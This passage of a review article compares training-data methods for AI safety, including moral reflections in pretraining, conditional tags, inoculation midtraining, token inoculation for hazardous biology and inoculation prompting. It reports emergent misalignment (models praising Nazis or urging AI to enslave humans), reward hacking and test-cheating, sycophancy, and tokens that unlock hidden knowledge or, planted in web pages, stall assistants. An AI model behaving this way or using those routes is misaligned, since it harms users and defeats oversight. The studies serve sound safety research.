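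Each reflection appears at a random point in its document, after a marker that also opens the assistant's replies in post-training. The model learns to predict both the document and the reflection. The researchers prevented the model from using the reflection as context when predicting the rest of the document, so it learns to continue the original text as if the reflection weren't there.

A language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote the reflections. To check their quality, six team members carried out 120 reviews and adjusted another model's instructions until its decisions to accept or reject a reflection matched theirs about 80% of the time. The team then used this second model to help choose the model that would write the reflections and improve that model's prompt.

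### The principles behind the comments

The writer followed a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, safety, honesty and political power. Minder and colleagues drafted it with AI agents and modelled it closely on Claude's constitution. Their constitution explicitly distinguishes depicting something from endorsing it.

Under the article on sexual violence, fiction or journalism about an assault violates the principle if it eroticises, glamorises or normalises the harm, but not if it is critical, empathetic or documentary. A novel that explores the consequences of an assault therefore supports the principle. Other violations include presenting coercion as seduction, stalking as romance, and victims as responsible for what happened to them.

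Under these rules, a survivor's memoir and a story that romanticises rape would both get a comment citing the article, but the comments should differ. The constitution directly addresses romanticised coercion, but Minder and colleagues didn't separately test whether these particular comments change how a model judges coercion.

### What the comments changed

Minder and colleagues trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens each, and five versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion each. At each size, one version was trained on ordinary data. A second, filtered version received harmful documents (those rated 3 or higher) as context but wasn't trained to predict them. The other three had reflections in their training data throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, or in both. All versions had the same post-training, with answers that expressed the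 constitution's values.

To test the models, the researchers had AI agents write 670 questions about practical situations and added eight written by hand. Each question had one option that followed the constitution and three that violated it. The small models chose whichever option appeared first about 95% of the time, so the researchers showed each question in four orders. They then chose the option o with the highest value of

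s(o) = Σ_r log p_r(letter beside option o),

where p_r is the probability in order r. Each option appears once in every position, so a fixed preference for one position cancels out.

They also used an existing set of dilemmas in which one action involves deception, the pursuit of power or another risk. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. The researchers checked the dataset's risk labels, found that only 42.8% were clearly correct, and used only the dilemmas with those labels.

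The table gives the improvement from having reflections throughout pretraining, compared with ordinary data, in percentage points.

| Measure | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the constitution | 11 | 12 |
| Correct answers on the harder questions | About 6 | About 18 |
| Reduction in risky choices | 2 | 18 |

At the larger size, the versions with reflections from the start also did better than the filtered version on both tests. Adding reflections only in midtraining made little difference to the model's values. But all three versions with reflections, including the midtraining-only one, resisted jailbreaks better than the filtered and ordinary versions, without refusing harmless requests noticeably more often.

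One risk was an exception, because the model trained on ordinary data was the least likely to resist human attempts to change its behaviour. Minder and colleagues trained each version only once, so their confidence intervals don't cover differences between training runs.

The comparison with filtering is weaker than it looks because the classifier was very imprecise. Filtering removed a lot of ordinary text from the training data, and many reflections were comments on ordinary text. A more accurate classifier might help either method.

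### Post-training has to match the comments

The 3-billion-parameter models with and without reflections had similar accuracy on the constitution before post-training (52.1% and 49.3%), but scored 66.7% and 55.2% afterwards. When Minder and colleagues used ordinary answers in post-training instead of answers in the style of the reflections, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. The version with reflections in both stages also had a much higher attack success rate, at 39% compared with 12%.

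In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article. The model with early reflections still cited that article in its replies, at 21% of its normal rate on average, while the model without reflections never did. The model with early reflections must have learned about the article in pretraining and carried that knowledge over into its behaviour as an assistant.

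Further training on chemistry examples weakened the results for all five versions. Early reflections still helped on the constitution and the dilemmas, but didn't clearly preserve the models' refusals. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to 20–60%, depending on the version. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into 60,000 chemistry examples brought it back to about 2%.

This is harder to reconcile with Maini and colleagues' claim that safety pretraining protects refusals during later fine-tuning. The two projects used different training text and fine-tuning subjects, and Maini and colleagues included many direct examples of refusal. Those examples may do more to make refusals last than moral context in general.

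### Explanation, refusals or simply more synthetic text?

Maini and colleagues' results can't isolate the effect of explaining why something is harmful. Their rewritten text contains explanations, but it also differs from the original pages in style, uses simpler language and includes many more conversations. A fair control would have the same model rewrite the same pages in the same formats without moral commentary. The refusals are easier to interpret because they closely resemble the behaviour the researchers later tested.

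Minder and colleagues ran some of the missing comparisons, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model. When they replaced the reflections with short summaries, the model did about as well on the constitution as one trained on ordinary data, so more synthetic text was not enough by itself. Reflections that gave reasons for refusing reduced risky choices in the dilemmas, but did worse on the constitution and on jailbreaks than the standard reflections.

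Explanation alone also seems insufficient. Third-person reflections had the same content and cited the same articles as first-person ones, but they hardly improved the model's answers on the constitution. First-person reflections may work better because they teach the model how a character responds, and post-training then makes that character the assistant. They also resemble the post-training answers more closely, so part of their advantage could come from style.

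In another comparison, the model learned to predict the reflections but not the harmful documents around them, and it again did little better on the constitution questions than a model trained on ordinary data. Perhaps a model needs to learn what a text describes before it can learn a useful reaction to it, which would be a reason for developers to keep the original text. But at this model size, even the best version answered only 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% by guessing, so these differences need checking in larger models.

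### Testimony and moral uniformity

Rewriting historical testimony can remove the witness's own words, which hold much of its value, and neither a safety test nor a quiz on general knowledge measures that loss. In one prompt, Maini and colleagues tell the model to include all the main ideas but remove or rephrase anything traumatic. A survivor's account of a massacre or an assault is traumatic by nature, so rewriting it as a lesson for schoolchildren could preserve the outline but remove the evidence of what the person saw and felt.

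Rewriting may be worse for texts with high scores. A graphic memoir of sexual assault might score 5, and the rewriting model could turn it into a conversation in which somebody asks for sexual material and is refused. A model trained on that conversation would learn to decline the subject instead of learning from the survivor's account.

Maini and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism that their method exposes models to difficult subjects instead of censoring them. They compare it with teaching children about violence and injustice in a classroom. This is a good argument against deleting the pages, but it doesn't justify replacing the originals when a developer could keep them alongside the lessons.

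Their measurements can also count the removal of useful information as an improvement. They report that rewriting made harmful phrases much rarer, but their list of such phrases for self-harm includes "suicide hotline", which often appears in advice on getting help. They accept that these phrases shouldn't disappear completely, because an explanation has to mention its subject.

Both methods also apply a few people's moral views to an enormous amount of text. In Maini and colleagues' scoring instructions, a comment that a corrupt government should be overthrown scores 4. A historical pamphlet against a dictatorship could receive the same score and be rewritten as a lesson against the opinion it expressed.

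Minder and colleagues are more careful about disagreement. In their guidelines, they tell the writer to present contested views without taking sides and to avoid lecturing. They also published their constitution, so readers can see which values they chose. But the constitution still contains positions on issues such as climate change, animal welfare and monopolies, and the reviewers did not separately score fairness on disputed questions.

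A comment can also misjudge a story because its writer sees only the text before the insertion point. An early chapter might make a controlling boyfriend seem charming so that readers understand why the heroine trusts him, and a later chapter might condemn his behaviour. A comment after the early chapter could treat the book as romanticising control. The rest of the novel would remain in the training data, but the model would also be trained on the wrong response to it, written as the assistant's character.

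## Does tagging harmful text during pretraining contain its influence?

Tagging works best when developers put the tag for good text in the prompt each time the model is used. In several experiments, models prompted this way wrote much less toxic text than untreated models and lost little general ability. Without a tag in the prompt, most of the benefit can disappear. In a 2026 experiment, researchers tried to confine certain behaviour to a tag, but ordinary words with a similar meaning brought much of it back.

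### How one model learns two distributions

The standard form of the method comes from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They call it conditional training. They divide each document into segments x_1, …, x_n, which are sentences or lines of code. A classifier gives each segment a score R(x_i), where a higher score means better text. A program then inserts a tag c_i in front of the segment, "good" if R(x_i) is at least a threshold t and "bad" if it is lower. Training minimises the sum over all segments of

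−log p(c_i, x_i | c_1, x_1, …, c_{i−1}, x_{i−1}).

Each loss term is the sum of the loss for predicting the tag and the loss for predicting the text given the tag, −log p(x_i | c_i, earlier segments). From the second part, the model learns how likely a text is given its tag. After training, developers put the good tag at the start, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed this tag in training.

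The tag is one more token in the context, and it changes the model's predictions for the text that follows, much as a newspaper's name at the top of a page would. The model doesn't need separate parameters for good and bad text. Suppose 10% of the segments in a corpus are bad, and at a certain point in an argument, the next word is an insult in 40% of the bad segments and 1% of the good ones. An ordinary model learns the average, 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 4.9%. A model trained with tags can learn to predict a 40% chance of an insult after the bad tag and a 1% chance after the good one. Filtering could also bring that chance down to 1%, but the model would learn nothing from the deleted segments.

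The same model's behavior without a tag depends on which text the developers left untagged. If they tagged everything, a prompt without a tag is unlike anything the model has seen. If they left a random sample of the corpus untagged, the model learns to predict insults at the ordinary rate of 4.9%. If they tagged only harmful text, as Maini and colleagues did with their harm tag, the untagged text is mostly harmless, so leaving out the tag should have much the same effect as adding a good tag.

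### Why some text has to stay untagged

The drawback of labelling everything is clearest in work on metadata, which is information about a document such as its source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%. The table compares this arrangement with three others. The scores are averages over ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, for models with 1.6 billion parameters and no domain name in the prompt.

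| Training data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No domain names | 55.7 |
| Domain names throughout | 50.3 |
| Pages with and without names mixed throughout, 90:10 | 56.4 |
| Names for the first 90%, then none | 56.7 |

The model trained with a domain name on every document scored 5.4 points lower than the ordinary model. Leaving a tenth of the text unlabelled prevented this loss, whether that text came at the end of training or was spread throughout. Gao and colleagues trained each version once, so the small differences between the other three models are less certain.

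The last stage of training, on unlabelled text, didn't erase what the model had learned about sources. When its prompt began with Wikipedia's web address, its output was several times less toxic than that of an ordinary model with no address. The address also reduced the ordinary model's toxicity, but by less. On a test of common sense, the model scored 53.6% with 4chan's address in the prompt, 54.7% with no address and 60.9% with a trivia site's address.

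A tag doesn't need to have a meaning before training. Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string and got the same average score as with the real names, apparently because the strings still showed the model which documents belonged together. A developer could therefore use an arbitrary new token as a harm tag, and the model would learn its meaning from the text that follows it.

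Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested labels closer to a harm tag. They scored each page from 0 to 5 for educational quality and mixed labelled and unlabelled text 90:10 throughout training. The quality labels didn't speed up learning, though full web addresses did. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gain Gao and colleagues reported, perhaps because they used different data, models and test software.

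But a label can be useful for control even if it doesn't help a model learn faster. Fan and colleagues found that labels for topic and format were effective for steering what a model wrote. They also showed how to strengthen a label's effect. At each step, the model calculates scores for every possible next token twice, once with the label (s_label) and once without it (s_none). The program then uses

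s_none + γ(s_label − s_none).

When γ is 1, this is the same as putting the label in the prompt. A larger γ amplifies the label's effect, and Fan and colleagues mostly used 1.5. The method requires two predictions for every token.

### The first experiments on toxicity

Korbak and colleagues pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In their toxicity experiment, they used the Detoxify classifier to score every sentence of the training text. The ordinary model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for the model trained with tags when it started from the good tag. Tagging segments worked substantially better than tagging whole documents.

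"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared tagging with filtering and with three methods that either give better text more weight or lower the probability of bad text. For toxicity, tagging gave the best combination of clean output and general ability. It was also the only method with one of the best trade-offs in all three tasks tested. The other two tasks were avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code. Filtering also performed well, and it did better than tagging on code style.

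Models that Korbak and colleagues trained with tags from the start always did better than models pretrained in the ordinary way and given tags only for the last half or last tenth of training. But tagged models could still be provoked into toxic replies. In one test, another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would do this, and the replies kept getting worse with no sign of levelling off.

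Detoxify chose the tags and also scored the results, which is the same circularity that Hartmann and colleagues described for Perspective.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) labeled passages with ordinary text instead of special tokens. One version put "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5" in front of a passage, and the other used a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." They trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters and tested them on RealToxicityPrompts, measuring how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

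With the non-toxic sentence in the prompt, this happened 61% less often than with an ordinary model. Filtering reduced it by only 17%, though the filter removed only the 4.1% of passages that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more. The models trained with sentence labels were also slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting offensive text, while filtering had made detection worse in earlier experiments.

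But most of the benefit came from including the label in the prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues report that the reduction in toxicity was 54 percentage points larger when the prompt included the sentence label, which suggests that toxicity fell by only about 7% without it. For the numeric label, the difference was 43 points.

The 7% reduction is smaller than the effect of filtering, which is evidence against containment. In the version with sentences, the researchers labelled 90% of the toxic passages and left about 65% of the corpus unlabelled. By calculation, only about 0.6% of the unlabelled passages were toxic. If the labels had fully contained the toxic passages' influence, an unlabelled prompt should have given results close to those of filtering. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 7% is an indirect estimate from averages over four models.

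### The 2025 rerun

Li and colleagues tried both kinds of label on Olmo-1B as a comparison for their 4chan experiment. The table gives average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the prompt included the label for non-toxic text. It repeats two earlier results for the model trained only on C4.

| Method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
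| Numeric label | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| Sentence label | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |
| Medium steering, no labels | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |

The labels roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen but hardly changed it on RealToxicityPrompts, where Prabhumoye and colleagues had reported a 61% fall. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues averaged the toxicity scores instead of counting prompts with at least one toxic continuation. They also appear to have added the labels to C4, which contains little openly toxic text, so their model would have had few examples of the toxic label from which to learn the difference.

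The labels also raised the loss, which Li and colleagues attribute to the artificial strings in the training text. Medium steering raised the loss by about the same amount and worked better than the labels on RealToxicityPrompts but worse on ToxiGen. The rerun therefore shows that a second research group could reduce toxicity with labels, but not that labels do so reliably for different kinds of prompt.

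### Do models absorb more from text marked as reliable?

The tags discussed so far affect what a model writes when they appear in the prompt. A tag might also affect how much the model learns from the text it marks. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). They fine-tuned models on artificial data in which one random string marked information that helped answer questions, and another marked information that didn't. When they then fine-tuned the models on new information, the models made more use of text marked with the first string.

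Fan and colleagues mention a related result by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that putting a special token in front of high-credibility data could help. According to Gao and colleagues, that experiment mixed invented biographies with unrelated text, and the token helped the model memorise the biographies.

These results make it plausible that a model could learn less from text marked as bad. But they concern whether information is useful or accurate, and harmful text can be both. A detailed account of how an abuser isolates his partner may help a model predict many other documents. If so, the model could learn it thoroughly despite the tag. The experiments on toxicity didn't measure how much the models learned from each tagged passage.

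### Inoculation Midtraining

Developers can also teach a model what a tag means before training it on the harmful examples. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 120-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia. The study covers fine-tuning data that teaches a useful trait and a harmful one together, where a developer wants to keep only the useful one.

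The researchers added a new token to the model's vocabulary as the name of a "quarantine" mode. The experiment had four stages:

1. In midtraining, the model read 300 million tokens of artificial documents about AI systems that misbehave in this mode for research purposes and behave well outside it. It also read 300 million tokens of ordinary pretraining text.
2. The researchers fine-tuned it on 200,000 ordinary conversations, which never mentioned the mode.
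3. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that placed the model in quarantine mode.
4. They tested it without the token.

In some versions of the third stage, the dangerous advice was also written in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or poetic language. These styles represented the useful traits that a developer would want to keep.

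The table gives the misalignment rate for dangerous advice and the average rate on six tests of other misconduct, such as deception or helping with forbidden requests. The first row is for a model with the same fine-tuning but no midtraining on the mode. None of the test prompts contained the new token, but the last three described in ordinary English an assistant that was in some "mode".

| Midtraining on the mode | Test prompt | Dangerous advice (%) | Other misconduct (%) |
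|---|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary | 49 | 41 |
| Yes | Ordinary | 21 | 17 |
| Yes | "Sandbox mode" | 38 | 27 |
| Yes | "Simulation mode" | 43 | 33 |
| Yes | "Quarantine mode" | 51 | 37 |

With an ordinary prompt, midtraining more than halved both rates, but all four styles still carried over to some extent. So what the model learned in quarantine mode still affected its output. But it could probably already produce these styles, since its pretraining data included German, for example. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn a new skill in quarantine mode and use it elsewhere.

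The method did worse than inoculation prompting, a simpler technique in which developers ask for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and omit the request when the model is in use. Models trained with inoculation prompting gave dangerous advice less often and showed about the same amount of other misconduct. They learned to use German and Shakespearean English about equally well under both methods, but learned to use capitals and poetic language better with inoculation prompting.

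When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward only dangerous advice, the tagged model with the broadest set of midtraining documents gave almost none on tests without the token in every run. With inoculation prompting, the behaviour spread in at least one run. But inoculation prompting did better when the researchers also rewarded models for following formatting instructions. The tagged models had partly learned to associate dangerous advice with those instructions.

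A more serious problem is that ordinary words can trigger the harmful behaviour. The phrase "quarantine mode" brought dangerous advice back to the level of the model without the special midtraining. Such phrases didn't have this effect before fine-tuning on dangerous advice, so the model must have linked related words to the harmful behaviour during that fine-tuning. The developers chose a new token partly because they can stop a model from generating it, but they can't block every word with a similar meaning.

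Other results suggest that the tag's meaning explains only part of the benefit. The researchers also tried documents in which the model only talks about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge in quarantine mode, or behaves equally well inside and outside it. On average, these documents lowered the rate of dangerous advice by about 9 percentage points and the rate of other misconduct by about 13. Training a model in any special context may make it less likely to carry over what it learns there to other contexts.

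More documents didn't always help. In a separate series of runs, 10 million tokens of midtraining documents had little effect. The rate of dangerous advice was lowest with 300 million tokens, at 26%, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model with too many examples of AI misconduct learns the misconduct better than the condition attached to it. This would fit Tice and colleagues' finding that examples of misaligned AI late in training made models worse. The method also didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, and on a 550-billion-parameter one it clearly reduced only the other misconduct. The researchers had tuned it for a model between those two sizes.

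### Marking dangerous knowledge instead of erasing it

A tag can also help a developer control access to knowledge. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) describe a method they call token inoculation. They continued pretraining finished assistants on biology papers, with a new token before each sentence they classed as hazardous. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The training data paired each question with the hazardous answer, preceded by the token, and also paired 500 of the questions with a refusal that had no token.

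When the model is deployed, the provider leaves the token out, so the model should refuse. The table compares the method with training on refusals alone and with RMU, the erasure method introduced earlier. All figures are percentages for a model with 14 billion parameters. The last four columns come from questions without answer options. "Usable detail" means that at least one of three language-model judges found information that could contribute to a biological hazard.

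| Method | Hazardous biology, correct | General and biological knowledge | Hazardous questions refused | Usable detail | Virology, correct | Virology, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 87.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 94.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |

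After RMU, the model guessed at answers, and its wrong answers sometimes still contained usable detail. Refusal training was safest but made the model much less useful. Token inoculation was a better compromise, though the model still refused 30% of harmless questions about virology. Lee and colleagues also tested four other models, and token inoculation had the best combined score for safety and usefulness on each.

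The marks in the biology papers contributed to the result. When the researchers left them out and used the token only in fine-tuning, the model answered 36.9% of the hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 17.9% with the full method.

The knowledge stayed in the model. When the provider put the token at the start of the reply, the model answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly, slightly more than the original. This could help a company serve approved researchers and the public with one model. It would be unsafe for a model that anyone can download, because users could insert the token themselves. Lee and colleagues exclude that case from their claims.

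Lee and colleagues also tested whether a model refuses more accurately when it knows the answers, by varying the share of correct answers among the marked examples from 30% to 100%. The better a model knew the hazardous material, the better it separated hazardous questions from harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. This supports the argument that a model needs some knowledge of a harm to recognise it, and fits Rathi and Radford's finding that models trained on filtered data were worse at telling branches of medicine apart. But the experiment started from assistants that already knew the subject, so it doesn't show what marking the text would do when a model first learns it.

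### When the tag is wrong, missing or supplied by a user

Wrongly giving a harmless document the bad tag does less damage than deleting it, because the model still learns from its facts and language. But such errors change what the model learns the tags mean. If a developer used the imprecise filter from the earlier invented example for tagging, most documents with the bad tag would be harmless. With the good tag in the prompt, the model would then avoid some harmless kinds of text too. For example, it might write less in African American English if the classifier marked such text as often as C4's word list did.

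In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the hazard score depended on how closely a sentence resembled others with laboratory terms such as "plasmid" or "CRISPR". In a review of immune disorders linked to the Epstein–Barr virus, it marked 7 of 18 sentences, including one about which immune cells control the infection. When the researchers marked 86% of sentences, the model became worse at virology, while marking 25% left more hazardous knowledge accessible without the token.

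If a classifier misses a harmful document, the model learns to treat it as good or ordinary text. For example, if a toxicity classifier passed stories that romanticise coercion, the good tag could make the model more likely to produce such stories. None of the experiments in this section tagged text by whether it depicts or endorses harm.

Users can type a tag themselves if it consists of ordinary text, such as 4chan's web address or the request for a toxic post that Prabhumoye and colleagues used as a label. A special token is easier to protect, because the provider can remove it from users' messages. The token's position can also matter. When Lee and colleagues put their token in the user's question instead of at the start of the reply, the 14-billion-parameter model refused 88.8% of hazardous questions, compared with 86.3% without the token.

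When the token appeared in the user's question, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused almost everything, including 99.2% of ordinary questions on subjects outside science. A user couldn't unlock the hazardous answers this way, but if someone hid the token in a web page that an assistant had to read, it might stop the assistant from working. Removing the token from all incoming text would prevent this. It wouldn't fix the leak in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, where a system prompt that mentioned a sandbox brought back some of the dangerous advice.

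## Does an explanatory context stop harmful fine-tuning examples from spreading?

An explanatory context often keeps harmful behavior from spreading, at least under ordinary test conditions. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In several experiments, researchers largely prevented this by changing only the prompts around the examples. Some prompts gave the harmful answer an innocent purpose, while others told the model to misbehave. Researchers have a plausible explanation for why this works, but it doesn't account for all the results.

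### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they first reported in 2025 and named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks. In each, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant replies with only code, which contains a security flaw, and no warning about it.

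The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some answers it claimed that AI systems should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or recommended something dangerous. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

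These rates depend heavily on the questions. The rate went up when the researchers asked the fine-tuned models to write their answers inside Python code. Misalignment seems stronger when a conversation resembles the training examples, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in everyday use.

Emergent misalignment doesn't require harmful-looking examples. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue sequences of numbers, and then deleted the instruction from the data. This left only lists of numbers, many of which have bad associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o models fine-tuned on these lists also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the test question had the same format as the training data. Lists generated without the instruction had almost no such effect.

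A base model from the Qwen family gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code, so post-training isn't necessary for the effect either. The base model gave them more often than the post-trained version, but the researchers had to put the questions inside a web program to get usable answers. This made it hard to tell a misaligned answer from more insecure code.

### The same code, requested for a class

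In the most informative control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the users' requests to ask explicitly for code with security flaws, for example to teach a class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

The assistant's answers are the same in both datasets, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. The datasets differ in what those answers imply about the assistant. A programmer who hides a flaw in a customer's website is betraying the customer, but one who writes the same code for a security course is doing what the teacher asked. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model generalises from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content.

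Another control shows that emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so, but they weren't broadly misaligned. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests.

In the teaching control, the user has a good reason for wanting insecure code and also asks for it openly, so the control can't show which of these prevents the misalignment. Experiments with inoculation prompting help to separate them, because the added instruction usually asks for the behavior without giving a good reason.

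### Inoculation prompting step by step

Two teams published tests of the method in October 2025, after discovering that they were working on the same idea. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate it with school mathematics problems. The researchers rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters, so the answer to a problem about how many clips Natalia sold begins "NATALIA VENDIÓ". Suppose a developer wants the model to learn to write in capitals but not in Spanish.

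1. Before the change, the training example consists of the question about Natalia and the Spanish answer in capitals.
2. The developer adds a system prompt, "You always speak in Spanish", and leaves the question and the answer as they are.
3. The developer does the same with every other example and fine-tunes the model on them.
4. When the model is in use, the developer leaves the added prompt out.

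GPT-4.1 models trained in this way almost never answered new questions in Spanish, but they still often used capitals. Models trained with a prompt about capitals instead kept answering in Spanish but almost never used capitals. The models separated the two habits even though they always appeared together in the training examples.

The separation wasn't always clean. The prompt about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 less likely to learn to write in capitals. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote English in capitals in 75% of its answers when a new system prompt asked it to be a concise, helpful assistant, but in only 35% when the prompt didn't ask it to be concise.

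A developer can also add the instruction to only part of a dataset. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, the model fine-tuned without the prompt used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

### Inoculation against emergent misalignment

Tan and colleagues then added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained the insecure code, another contained reward hacking, and the third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the prompt greatly reduced the rate of misaligned answers when the researchers tested the models without it. It also reduced misaligned answers in GPT-4.1-mini and a larger Qwen model.

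The method kept bad coding from leading to bad behaviour elsewhere, but the models still learned the narrow behaviours. They wrote insecure code, cheated on simple tasks and expressed odd tastes, even without the added prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt described general malice and not the particular habit.

A prompt that gives no justification for the behaviour can therefore protect a model too, so the good reason in the teaching control may not have been essential. Tan and colleagues think the request for insecure code was itself a form of inoculation. In support, they found that models trained on the teaching version wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original.

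But the wording of the added prompt does matter. The insecure-code models were protected by a prompt stating that their code often contained subtle errors. A placebo with nearly the same wording, which mentioned only that users often asked for code, did not protect them. This is good evidence that the prompt has to describe the behaviour, and that an unusual prompt is not enough by itself.

### Learning a skill from flawed answers

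Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, looked more closely at whether a model can still learn something useful, using four tasks whose training answers teach both a skill and a bad habit. They put the instruction in the user's message instead of the system prompt.

| Training task | Model | Bad habit | Effect of the better instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Qwen 2 base, 7 billion parameters | Writing code that passes only the test shown | More correct solutions and less cheating |
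| Scoring restaurant reviews | Llama 3, 8 billion | Giving high scores to reviews that mention ambiance | Recovery of most of the lost accuracy |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Gemma, 2 billion | Agreeing with the user's answer | Less agreement with wrong answers, slightly lower accuracy |
| Replying to opinions on Reddit | Qwen 2 base, 7 billion | Insulting the other person | Less harassment and slightly more persuasive replies |

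In the Python task, every training answer cheated by returning the value that the visible test expected. Yet with two of the four instructions tested, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. It could apparently learn to write Python and follow the format from these answers without learning to cheat.

The Reddit task is closest to the problem of toxic text. The researchers chose about 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies and added an instruction to each training prompt asking for a mean or harassing reply. Four of the five instructions they tested reduced harassment more than training without one and then asking the model to be polite when it was used. The gain in persuasiveness is less certain, because it was judged by a language model that may rate polite replies higher.

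Small changes in wording could make a large difference. In the mathematics task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but not the agreement with wrong answers.

The method also made two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to behave badly when asked. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken as training goes on. When the training data did not contain the bad habit, the added instructions did not significantly harm the skills being taught, although the Reddit model became worse at following instructions in general.

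### Why a stronger instruction protects better

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model. T₀ is how strongly the original language model shows a trait with an ordinary prompt, T_s is how strongly it shows the trait with the added instruction s, and T* is how strongly the training answers show it.

If training succeeds completely, the model reaches T* when it has the instruction, so training has changed it by T* − T_s. Suppose that a share k of this change carries over to ordinary prompts. After training, the strength of the trait with an ordinary prompt is then

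T₀ + k(T* − T_s).

Here is an example with invented numbers. The original model cheats on 5% of tasks, the training answers cheat on 90%, and k is 0.8. If the original model ignores the instruction, T_s is also 5%, and the trained model cheats on 5 + 0.8 × 85 = 73% of tasks with an ordinary prompt. If the instruction makes the original model cheat on 85% of tasks, the model has little left to learn, and the trained model cheats on only 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9% of tasks with an ordinary prompt.

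The same formula applies to the skill a developer wants to keep, so an instruction that also brings out that skill leaves less of it for training to teach. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief answers with an instruction to be brief. The model learned nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. But when the answers were empathetic and playful and the instruction asked for playfulness, the model also failed to learn empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic and the instruction had brought out both.

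In these tests, k was usually close to 1, which means that most of what the model learned with the instruction also affected its answers without it. The instructions therefore seem to work differently from tags in pretraining and midtraining, which tie behaviour to a label. If k were far below 1, any unusual instruction would give some protection, because the model would tie whatever it learned to that instruction. In the four main tasks, irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" generally worked much worse than relevant ones.

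Developers can also use the formula to choose an instruction without training a model on each candidate. They can try several instructions on the original model and pick the one that brings out the unwanted trait most strongly. Across the tasks, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and how well it protected the model ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

The rule has exceptions. None of the instructions made the Qwen base model cheat at Python before training, probably because it hadn't learned to follow instructions, yet they still protected it. Three instructions that strongly encouraged agreement with the user gave little protection. A model already trained as an assistant may also refuse to show the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its standard prompts often failed to bring out bad advice or broader misalignment, perhaps for this reason, and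 that asking the model to play a villainous advisor produced a stronger response.

### Does the instruction explain the behaviour away?

Both teams suspect that the instruction reduces how much training has to change the model. Without it, the model is unlikely to write insecure code, so training has to make such code more likely, and one way to do that is to make the model malicious in general. A prompt that already describes the assistant as malicious makes the code more likely from the start, so the model's usual character can stay much the same.

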